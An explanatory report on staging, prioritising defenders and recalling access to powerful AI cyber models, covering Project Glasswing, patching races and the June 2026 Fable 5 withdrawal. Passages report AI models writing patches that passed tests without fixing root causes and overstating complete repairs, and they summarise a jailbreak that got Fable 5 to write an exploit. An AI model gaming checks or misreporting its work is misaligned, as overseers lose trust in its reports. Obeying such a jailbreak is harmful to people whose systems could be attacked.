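Hua and Watson find that in equilibrium the stakes start small and rise gradually to the maximum, and that some cooperation is possible however many bad workers there are. On a given schedule, the workers with the most to gain from betrayal are the least willing to wait. In a laboratory experiment they cite, people who could start small and raise the stakes built trust even when they knew very little about each other.

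*Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) considers two partners who are each unsure whether the other can be trusted. The trustworthy and untrustworthy types separate quickly in the best equilibria, but not in the outcome that a strict condition on renegotiation selects. Holders face a similar temptation to revise their plans, so publishing a slow schedule helps only if the holder will stick to it. After two clean months, a holder may want to widen access early, and a misuser who expects this has a reason to wait.

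Starting small is less useful when misusers want something that only the full capability provides. In Hua and Watson's game, a small betrayal brings a small gain. But a misuser who needs the full version of a model for a single attack gains nothing from abusing a weak trial version, so no schedule will expose them early. The game also ends as soon as the worker betrays the manager, whereas a holder may not notice misuse for months. Staging therefore works best against cumulative harm that is visible on a small scale. Recipients who have passed a trial still need auditing at least as closely as before, because a patient misuser would wait until then to act.

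## Giving defenders access first

Staged access can also protect people directly, because defenders who get access first can remove weaknesses that attackers would otherwise have exploited. This works well for software, because once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, an attacker who later gets the same AI model can no longer use that flaw. The fixes help even against a misuser who gains access by behaving perfectly through every trial, since fewer flaws remain to exploit.

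### Three approaches to differential access

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, call this strategy *differential access*: shaping access to AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain as large an advantage over attackers as possible. They coined the term in 2025, when they and their colleagues proposed three approaches for AI developers:

| Approach | Suitable capabilities | What the developer does | Main drawback |
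|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower risk, such as those that open models already offer | Opens the capability widely and helps important defenders adopt it | Attackers can use it too |
| Manage Access | Medium to higher risk | Admits vetted defenders and controls which functions each can use | Complex to run, and slows adoption |
| Deny by Default | Highest risk, such as attack skills on a par with a state's | Admits a few selected defenders under close monitoring | Most defenders get no direct access |

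Developers can blend these approaches by considering how securely each defender could use the capability and how much other people depend on that defender. The maker of a widely used operating system does well on both counts. Customers depend just as much on a water utility, but it may have nobody who can run a powerful model safely. Even Deny by Default gives some defenders access, because refusing everyone would leave defenders unprepared for attackers who steal the model or build their own.

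None of this settles how long the head start should last.

### The race between patching and exploiting

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to calculate the best length for the defenders' head start. They use a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory first announces when the defender and the attacker will each get its new model. The two then race over a small number of software flaws for 48 one-week rounds.

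The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually, and all of them have it after about nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once the patch has shipped, the attacker can also build an exploit by comparing the old and new versions of the software. Each week of attack on a flaw does 1 unit of damage, multiplied by the share of users still unprotected.

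Each side attempts one step a week on one flaw, and its AI model determines the chance of success. A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, with the probabilities that Landolt and colleagues use, gives these averages:

| Model that both sides have | Weeks until the defender ships a patch | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit |
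|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 | 39 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 21 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10 | 7 |

Better models speed up both attackers and defenders, but they help attackers more. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the patch ships after about 10 weeks and the exploit is ready after about 12. This puts the defender ahead again, although users still need time to install the patch.

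The laboratory has three options. A *public release* gives the new model to both sides at once. An *embargo* gives it to neither. A *pre-release* gives it to the defender immediately and to the attacker only after a chosen number of weeks. The defender's welfare starts at zero and falls by the damage it suffers plus a small penalty for each step it takes.

| Who has which model | Defender's welfare | Attack frequency |
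|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | −13.79 | 0.27 |
| Both have Mythos Preview | −13.22 | 0.34 |
| The defender has Mythos Preview, the attacker Opus 4.6 | −9.47 | 0.26 |

So when both sides have access to each new generation, several generations of progress leave the defender barely better off, and attacks become more frequent. A one-generation lead helps the defender far more. An embargo creates no lead, because both sides stay on the old model.

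Landolt and colleagues also count a loss of 0.05 units for each week of waiting. With that loss included, the best window is 24 weeks when there are two flaws to repair. It improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units compared with public release, while the delay loses 1.2 units. With one flaw, the best window is about 12 weeks. That window can end before every user has installed the patch, because an attacker who has just received the new model still needs several weeks to build an exploit.

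### How far to trust the 24 weeks

Landolt and colleagues say that their result supports a strategy and not a precise duration, and their caution is justified. They had no data on the losses caused by delay, so they tried a range of values and picked one for which a limited window is best. If each week of delay caused a loss of more than about 0.145 units, a 24-week window would be worse than immediate release. They also assume that the laboratory treats the defender's losses as its own. A laboratory that bore only a third of those losses would gain 1.16 units from the 24-week window but lose 1.2 from the delay, so it would rather release the model to everyone immediately.

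Nobody has measured how often an AI model completes each step in a week, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate the success probabilities from test results. When they varied the estimates in line with the simulated experts' disagreements, a pre-release was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models. But the five simulated experts probably share GPT-5.1's mistakes, so their disagreements are likely to understate the uncertainty.

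At least one of the panel's estimates looks too low. Its rate for turning patches into exploits implies that an attacker with Mythos Preview needs more than three weeks to do so, but Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that this now takes hours. They found that this rate affected the results least and that the rates for writing and testing patches affected them most, so the case for giving defenders a window of early access depends mainly on how good AI is at those two tasks.

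The model also assumes that attackers have no access until the window closes. But outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and a rival's AI model could also end the window early. If attackers had a 3% chance each week of getting an equivalent model, a planned 24-week window would have a 48% chance of lasting to the end, and its average length would be about 17 weeks. A shorter window would still be useful, but defenders should repair the worst flaws first instead of planning around the full period.

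The best window length also depends on the number of flaws. It doubles from 12 to 24 weeks when the defender has two flaws instead of one, because the defender can work on only one at a time. Large software projects may have hundreds of flaws, but they also have more people to fix them, so the right length depends heavily on how fast defenders can make repairs.

### Giving defenders a reason to use the window

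In Landolt and colleagues' game, the defender always works as hard as it can. A real company may not, especially if other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies how to combine early access with liability. In its model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. Early access gives the bank time to make repairs before an attack can begin, and liability determines how much effort it puts in, so each is more useful when combined with the other.

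Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it, because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws soon has a reason to hurry. Suppose full liability leads the bank to spend 4 units more on repairs than partial liability would. If the attacker didn't react, expected harm would fall from 20 units to 14, and the extra spending would be worthwhile. But if the attacker hurries and harm falls only to 17, the extra 4 units of spending prevent only 3 units of harm.

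During a window the attacker can't start early, so the same effort by the bank achieves more. The optimal level of liability therefore doesn't fall as the window gets longer, and in Gans's main case full liability becomes optimal once the window is long enough. But a long window also delays the model's benefits for everyone else, so the best policy may be a shorter window with partial liability.

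The value of wider access also determines whether to have a window at all. In a simpler case than Gans's, a model would be useful for 50 weeks, and wider access to it is worth v units a week. Releasing it immediately leads to 100 units of harm, while a ten-week window for defenders cuts that to 50.

| Policy | Total value | When it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | 0 | v below 1.25 |
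| Ten-week window, then release | 40v − 50 | v between 1.25 and 5 |
| Release immediately | 50v − 100 | v above 5 |

Now suppose that AI improves and helps both attackers and defenders find more flaws. Immediate release might then do 150 units of harm, and release after ten weeks only 30, because the bank fixes more flaws in the same time. Staging would be best for any v between 0.75 and 12. Gans likewise finds that shared improvements in search widen the range of cases in which staging is best, but don't necessarily call for longer windows.

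Gans's analysis applies when the bank's exposure is small to begin with. That is a reasonable assumption for a well-run bank, but perhaps not for a hospital with decades of old software.

### What Project Glasswing's partners achieved

Project Glasswing, described in Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), is the best real test of a defensive window so far. The 12 launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Some had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project in April 2026. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

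Mozilla had one of the clearest successes. It used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. According to Landolt and colleagues, that was roughly ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6.

The window was much shorter than 24 weeks. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, launched publicly about two months after the restricted release, according to CNBC and Guardian reports reposted by Low (2026). In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus treats the quick change of policy as a sign that the original alarm was overdone. But Anthropic had added safeguards to the public version, so ordinary customers did not get everything the partners had.

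Two months is also short compared with how long repairs usually take. Mosk looked at flaws that outside researchers had reported to companies in Project Glasswing through a programme called the Zero Day Initiative. Before the companies had access to the model, they fixed only 28% of these flaws within 90 days.

To measure the effect of access, Mosk compared 13 companies and organisations in the project with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models. Before the launch, each member of the Glasswing group published an average of 29 flaws a month. After it, that rate rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, and disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The extra flaws seem to be new discoveries rather than old reports released all at once. The typical delay between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number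 of flaws that companies said their own staff had found rose from about 4 a month to 32.

The size of the effect is less certain. When Mosk used 26 large firms outside China as the comparison, the increase was only about 40% and borderline statistically significant. That comparison ended in May, before the sharpest rise, because some of those firms may have joined in June. Chinese firms are smaller on average and follow different disclosure rules, but a test using a made-up launch date a year earlier found no effect, which makes the main result more convincing.

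It is harder to tell whether any of this prevented attacks. Relative to Chinese firms, the share of the group's published flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, but only because companies published many more flaws that nobody was attacking. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the group's newly published flaws a month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch.

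This is good news in one respect, since publishing twice as many flaws could have given attackers twice as many targets. Mosk's data rule out a doubling of successful exploits, though not a moderate rise. They don't yet show that early access prevented attacks. That effect might take longer to appear, because most of the exploits attackers used between April and September probably predated the project.

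### Fixes that lag behind findings

Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of what it finds. The results in the ledger are much less encouraging. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in November the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, the people who look after each project.

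The backlog of unfixed flaws is also growing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes and 2,096 reports to maintainers in September. Over the next two months, the number of flaws awaiting a fix more than doubled, while the number fixed rose by 15. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the total at 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made only 7,349 public. Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419.

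These figures are compatible with Mosk's. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only the open-source findings that Anthropic reports itself. It omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly repair. It can also be out of date, since Anthropic published it in May and did not update it until early September. Mosk found that the companies in the project fixed reported flaws about as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%, but that result covers only flaws they had fixed and disclosed by the end of the study.

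The most plausible explanation is that large companies could keep up and many open-source projects could not. Suppose a project has 300 serious flaws and its volunteers can fix ten a week. Even if a model finds all 300 on the first day, they will have fixed only 90 after nine weeks and 240 after 24. The model can only help them choose which to fix first, and meanwhile attackers have a reason to steal the list of unfixed flaws.

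Checking the findings takes time as well. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It therefore began offering free scans to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck objects that this passes the checking to maintainers. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Letting projects opt in at least gives maintainers some control over how much extra work they take on.

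### Whether AI repairs as well as it attacks

AI could shorten the queue by writing the patches too. Heldt, Turk and colleagues tested this in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), using five software environments whose flaws had no published solutions for the models to look up. They gave seven AI systems paired tasks, one to exploit a flaw and one to repair it, and scored each task from 0 to 1. A repair also had to keep the software working.

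| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

AI did better at repair in two environments and better at attack in three. The two scores measure different things, so small differences mean little, but the repair scores of zero stand out. The balance also varied between AI systems. On 209 publicly known memory flaws, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs. The older GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 161 attacks and 175 repairs, so it favoured defenders mainly because it was worse at attacking.

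Some repairs also blocked one attack but not others. In 92 of 524 test periods in which the original exploit no longer worked, at least one other exploit did. Some of those periods involved unfinished patches, so this is not the failure rate of final repairs. In another experiment, an AI attacker that could read and respond to each patch won 115 of 117 rounds. That total includes rounds in which the patch broke the software, and the rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not independent tests.

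The AI systems also judged their own work poorly. In the private environments, they reported a complete repair in 12 attempts, but nine of those earned less than full marks. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, found similar problems when two leading models tried to patch six complex flaws. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code or added checks that passed the tests without removing the cause.

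This matters more to the theory of defensive windows than the exact number of weeks. In Landolt and colleagues' game, AI is better at each defensive step than at the matching offensive one, and every patch that ships is sound. Heldt and colleagues' results suggest that the value of a head start varies a lot with the type of flaw, though they may not represent software in general because the team chose environments it knew well. Where AI attacks well but repairs badly, human engineers have to do most of the repairs, so the window should be long enough for them to do that work.

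### Defenders who are left out

Many defenders are left out of the first group. They have the old model during the defensive window, then get the new one at the same time as attackers. R Street's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* warns that the longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the best tools, the longer they stay exposed.

One reply is that most of these organisations don't write the software they depend on. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update is safer, whether or not it has access to an AI model. Starting with the biggest suppliers therefore protects many people beyond the organisations that receive access. Mosk found that the main distributors of Linux, an open-source operating system, took a median of one day to ship fixes for flaws in the group's software, both before and after the launch. But users still have to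 install the fixes, and Landolt and colleagues' figure of about nine weeks is an average for the software sector, so a hospital that can't switch off its equipment may take much longer.

Other software may also have benefited indirectly. Outside researchers who had worked only on code from the Glasswing group reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in code from other non-Chinese suppliers. Mosk attributes this to researchers moving to code where they did not have to compete with Mythos Preview. But part of the fall in the Glasswing group's code may have started before the launch.

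These indirect benefits don't help with systems that an organisation has built or configured itself. Nor would giving every small defender an account. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that access is wasted on organisations without the staff, money and time to use it, and they propose a programme modelled on the rapid development of Covid-19 vaccines:

1. Governments decide which defenders need help first, either because they serve many others, as cloud companies do, or because an attack on them would do the most damage.
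2. AI developers, security companies and operators turn general models into tools that suit a particular setting, such as a water plant, and test them on replicas before using them on live systems.
3. Engineers work inside the organisations that can't install the tools alone.

The second step has a small precedent in ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, which is investing more than $40 million in tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals' systems. A holder could also run the model on other organisations' behalf to test their systems.

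Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*, support the case for funding with a model in which defenders copy whichever strategy pays best. When attacks are common, defence is worthwhile only if

c < p(b + w)

Here c is the cost of defence, p is the chance that it works, b is the benefit of avoiding a breach and w is the loss from one. In one of the paper's examples, p is 0.09, b is 0.37, w is 0.43 and c is 0.34. Defence is then worth at most 0.07, which is less than it costs, so defenders stop protecting themselves and attacks continue.

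Bashir and colleagues then add a small group that always uses strong defence. More defenders adopt it as a result, but its high cost prevents a lasting improvement. When a subsidy covers the extra cost for the committed group, strong defence spreads much further and successful attacks fall. This spread depends on defenders copying others, which may not always be possible. A clinic may see that a subsidised hospital is safer and still be unable to afford the same protection, so it would probably need its own subsidy.

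Anthropic has widened access since the first round. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its programme for verifying security professionals and created three levels of access. This helps defenders who have the skills but lacked an invitation.

Firms in China and Russia remain excluded at every level. The security reason is obvious, but the exclusion also harms people elsewhere. Mosk notes that the Chinese products attackers exploit are mostly routers and cameras, which they infect in large numbers and use as networks. The owners of those devices and the victims of attacks launched from them live in many countries. A holder that doesn't trust a manufacturer with the model could still search the manufacturer's products for flaws and report them.

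## Keeping access reversible

Trials and audits are more useful if the holder can still end access after seeing the results. But a capability that the holder can take back is often less useful than one it hands over completely. In the 1970s, economists worked out when it is worth giving up some usefulness to keep a decision reversible.

### The value of keeping an option open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that preserving a natural area instead of developing it has an extra value when a government expects to learn more about what the area is worth, because the government stays free to act on what it learns. It can clear a preserved forest later, but it can't restore an ancient forest that it has cleared. The extra value exists even for a government that doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment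 Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible options too often.

Suppose a holder can either publish an AI model for anyone to download or offer it as a service on its own computers. The model is 70% likely to be mostly harmless, in which case publishing it brings a net benefit of 100 units per period. Otherwise, publishing it brings a net loss of 150 units per period. The service is worth 20 units less per period in either case, because some users can't adapt the model to their needs. After the first of two periods, the holder learns whether the model is harmful and can then withdraw the service but not the published model.

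| Option | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the model | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Offer a service | 5 | 56 | 61 |
| Offer a service, but learn nothing | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The service is better overall, even though publishing yields 20 more units in the first period. A planner who made Henry's mistake would compare an average of 25 units per period from publishing with 5 from the service, over two periods, and would publish.

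The last row shows the first way the argument can fail. A holder that learns nothing gives up 20 units per period for an option it never uses. In this example, the service is the better choice only if the holder has at least a 78% chance of finding out whether the model is harmful. The option to withdraw is also worthless if nothing the holder could learn would lead it to withdraw.

The argument can also fail when delay does lasting damage. Suppose the holder refuses everyone for the first period, and outside research reveals in the meantime whether the model is harmful. The total is then 70, which beats both publishing and the service. But if attackers use that time to break into systems that defenders could have protected with the model, causing 30 units of harm, the total falls to 40. The holder can reverse the refusal by granting access later, but that would not undo the break-ins.

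### What recall can undo

The value of recall depends on what the recipient still has afterwards. The table starts with the capabilities that are easiest to take back.

| Capability | How the holder can end access | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Close the account | Earlier answers, such as exploit code, and anything built with them |
| Licence that expires | Refuse to renew it | Full use until it expires, earlier results, and a locked copy that an expert might unlock |
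| Physical device | Buy it back, collect it or seize it | The device until the holder recovers it, and whatever the recipient learned by taking it apart |
| Released model weights | Ask known recipients to delete them | A working copy that the recipient can modify and pass on |
| Knowledge already learned | None | Everything |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. The weights of a hosted model stay on the holder's computers, but a recipient can still use the model's answers to build something they keep. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the answers of a larger one. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as almost certainly how Chinese laboratories largely caught up with American models in the past. Closing the recipient's account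 afterwards doesn't affect the student model, so the holder has to catch distillation while it is happening.

### Recall and detection need each other

In the running example, vetting admits 940.5 honest applicants and one misuser on average, for an expected total of 440.5. Suppose an audit at the end of each month has a 50% chance of catching the misuser and ending their access. The misuser then keeps access for an average of two months instead of ten. Expected harm falls from 500 units to about 100, and the expected total rises to about 841.

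Neither half of this arrangement achieves anything by itself. If the holder catches the misuser but can't end their access, the harm continues and the total stays at 440.5. It also stays at 440.5 if the holder could end anyone's access but never finds out whose to end. (This assumes that the audits don't deter misuse and that nobody else, such as the police, can stop it.)

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let m be the average number of months before an audit catches the misuser, and let r be the share of the misuser's later harm that recall prevents. The gain is then 50r(10 − m), which gives these totals:

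| Chance of detection each month | Recall prevents nothing | Recall prevents half | Recall prevents everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 440.5 | 440.5 | 440.5 |
| 25% | 440.5 | 596.1 | 751.8 |
| 50% | 440.5 | 640.5 | 840.6 |

Doubling the chance of detection from 25% to 50% adds about 89 units if recall is fully effective, 44 if it is half effective and none if it is ineffective. A holder that has already published a model's weights cannot effectively recall them, so it gains little from better monitoring except when deciding what to release next.

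If the holder can't identify the misuser, cutting everyone off would lose about 44 units a month, because the honest recipients produce about 94 units of benefit and the misuser does 50 units of harm. A blanket recall becomes worthwhile only when the holder expects about two or more active misusers.

If the holder mistakenly recalls access from 1% of honest recipients each month and never restores it, the programme loses about 41 units over ten months. Restoring access after a month reduces the loss to about 8 units.

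### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered a recall that ended up cutting off everyone's access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

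On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A holder that wants to be able to withdraw one group's access needs to know in advance who belongs to that group.

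The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a fuller account, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

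Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's own tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight other models it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but its account has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, said that the prompts were for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). If she and Anthropic are right, the recall prevented little harm from this jailbreak, because an attacker could have got the same help from other models. The government may have feared that broader jailbreaks would follow, but it published no evidence of one.

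Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it had the stronger safeguards. This decision makes more sense as a judgement about users than about models, since the government knew who would be using Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic announced that access to both models was restored, although the day before it had still been negotiating Mythos 5 access for other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

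Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks the technique Amazon found more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, so some of the disruption to users continued after the recall ended.

Critics thought the shutdown had done more harm than the jailbreak could. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) quotes an open letter complaining that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", created uncertainty in the market and put American leadership in AI at risk. Security experts told Axios that AI companies might now remove abilities that defenders rely on, for fear of a similar order. Nobody has measured these losses or counted any attacks that the shutdown prevented.

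The government's legal power to restrict access was much less clear than Anthropic's technical ability to switch the models off. Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time anyone had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is uncertain whether using a model remotely counts as an export, since the weights never leave the company's servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that the letter targeted the models themselves without identifying any particular outputs as the problem.

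### Buying back Stinger missiles

Recall is much harder when the recipient has a physical device. In 1986, the CIA began giving Afghan rebels Stingers, portable missiles that home in on an aircraft's heat, to use against Soviet forces. It gave away between 2,000 and 2,500 of them, according to Coll's *Ghost Wars*. After Soviet troops left in 1989, the CIA worried that terrorists would buy the remaining missiles and fire them at airliners. Iran had already acquired a few.

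Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton authorised a secret programme to buy the missiles back. The usual price was $80,000 to $150,000 each, and Pakistan's intelligence service did most of the buying for a commission. The CIA had recorded serial numbers, so it knew roughly how many missiles it had handed out, but it could not track them once they were in Afghanistan. In 1996, it estimated that about 600, roughly a quarter of the original number, were still unaccounted for. Buying all of them at the usual price would have cost between $48 million and $90 million.

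That September, the CIA officer Gary Schroen flew to Kabul to ask Ahmed Shah Massoud, the government's defence minister, to sell his missiles and collect others in the north. Massoud had received only eight and still had them all. He agreed to help, but less than a week after Schroen left, the Taliban captured Kabul and Massoud retreated north.

Coll writes that in the mid-1990s the CIA spent about as much buying back Stingers as the rest of the US government gave Afghanistan in humanitarian aid. The money went to warlords who were destroying the country's towns and cities. They were willing to sell partly because aircraft mattered little in their civil war. A group that planned to shoot down an airliner would have had much less reason to sell. A buy-back therefore tends to recover the least dangerous missiles first, and the number recovered can make it look more successful than it is.

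After the attacks of September 2001, US forces bought back 26 missiles through a middleman in Kandahar, and more than 200 were still missing, according to an unnamed source quoted by Dawn. But an analyst told RFE/RL that some of the missing missiles may never have left Pakistan and that many were probably past their use-by date. Some that the CIA could not buy back may therefore have stopped working.

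### Nuclear fuel that must go back

A holder is in a stronger position if it settles the terms of return before handing anything over. In February 2005, Russia agreed to fuel Iran's first nuclear power station, at Bushehr, on condition that Iran send back the spent fuel, as DW's *Iran Signs Russian Nuclear Deal* (2005) reports. Spent fuel contains plutonium, which a state can separate and use in a bomb. Iran had no known plant for separating plutonium but had carried out related experiments, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia, Iran Sign Deal to Fuel Bushehr Reactor*.

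Iran initially rejected the condition that it return the fuel, and accepted it only after negotiations that delayed the power station, Nuclear Engineering International reports. The deal covered about 100 tonnes of fuel, which Iran would return at its own expense after about ten years. The United States had opposed the project for years but dropped its opposition once Russia had secured the return of the fuel, according to Arms Control Today's *Bushehr Fuel Loading Commences*.

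Unlike the CIA in Afghanistan, Russia asked for the promise to return spent fuel while Iran still needed fuel, and it could refuse to supply more if Iran broke the promise. Spent fuel is also heavy, highly radioactive and easy to count, so it is harder to hide than a portable missile. But the plutonium in it would stay in Iran for years before the fuel was returned, and during that time the arrangement would depend on IAEA inspectors noticing any diversion. Russia also could not take back what Iranian engineers had learned from running the reactor.

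The US Atomic Energy Act also relies on rights of return. Most agreements to supply nuclear technology to states without nuclear weapons must let the United States demand its material and equipment back if the other state explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. This right may deter a state that wants to keep trading with the United States. It is less useful for recovering the material, because a state that has just tested a bomb is unlikely to return what it could use to build another.

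### Chips whose licences lapse

An expiring licence removes the need for the recipient's cooperation. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, applies this idea to the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Under "offline licensing", a chip works only while it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. A typical design has four steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a key in the chip that lets it recognise the regulator's digital signature.
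2. The regulator signs a licence that allows that particular chip to do a limited amount of computing.
3. The chip's built-in software checks the signature and keeps track of how much of the allowance is left.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner gets a new licence.

The regulator can restrict a smuggled chip by refusing its next licence, without having to find the chip or send it a message. Petrie thinks a software update could add a basic version of this licensing to some existing chips, including Nvidia's H100, which appears to have the necessary security features. Someone with the right equipment could still remove the restriction by tampering with a chip, but doing this reliably to thousands of chips would be difficult and expensive.

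The length of the licence determines how quickly a recall takes effect. In the standing example, suppose audits still have a 50% chance of catching the misuser each month, but the holder can end access only when a three-month licence expires. Expected harm is then about 171 units instead of 100. A shorter licence would reduce the harm, but honest owners would have to renew more often, and a failure of the licensing system would shut them down sooner.

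Chip licences also don't restrict models that are already trained, because the owner can move them to other chips, and small models run on ordinary computers.

Nvidia opposes any built-in means of disabling its chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, argues that hackers and hostile states would exploit one. The company has a commercial interest in chips that foreign customers trust, but the risk is real. An expiring licence carries less of this risk than a remote switch. A thief who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences to anyone, but could not use the key to shut down chips that already had a licence.

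### Dependence and abuse

Recipients depend on whoever can recall a capability, and that party may do so for reasons unrelated to misuse. The June shutdown gave people outside the United States a concrete reason to worry about this. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that a British politician complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that others could unplug a country overnight if it depended on their technology.

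The June order had precedents. The French AI and Digital Council points out that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order. A French judge at the International Criminal Court, Nicolas Guillou, has lost access to American digital services because of US sanctions. Neither was a response to misuse of a dangerous capability. Even the motive for the June order was disputed. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Rozenshtein notes that on the least charitable reading, the order was part of a campaign to punish the company.

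Arbitrary recall also deters honest recipients more than misusers. Suppose an honest recipient in the standing example must spend 0.5 units on training and software before gaining 0.1 units a month. Ten months of secure access would give it a net gain of 0.5 units. If there is a 20% chance at the end of each month that the holder will cut it off for no good reason, the recipient can expect only about 4.5 months of access, worth less than the 0.5 units it must spend, so it will not apply. A misuser who needs the capability for only one month will still apply.

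Whoever holds the power to revoke access may also lose it by using it carelessly, because recipients may move to suppliers who can't cut them off. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control could increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to rely less on American AI later. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* describes a proposed EU law meant to ensure that no supplier has a "kill switch" over sensitive public computing. If customers respond by downloading models and running them on their own computers, nobody can revoke their access.

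But that doesn't mean access should be irrevocable. A holder that can't take a capability back has to be stricter about who gets it. In the standing example, about 93% of honest applicants get access under the best pass mark with the audits and recall described above, compared with about 82% without recall. That difference would leave more than 100 honest people with no access, which is worse for them than having access they might lose.

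The better answer is to limit the power of recall. The open letter in June called for transparent enforcement, time to fix problems, and no more restriction than public safety requires. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law. Allowing time to fix problems is reasonable when harm builds up slowly, but a holder that suspects serious misuse needs to act at once.

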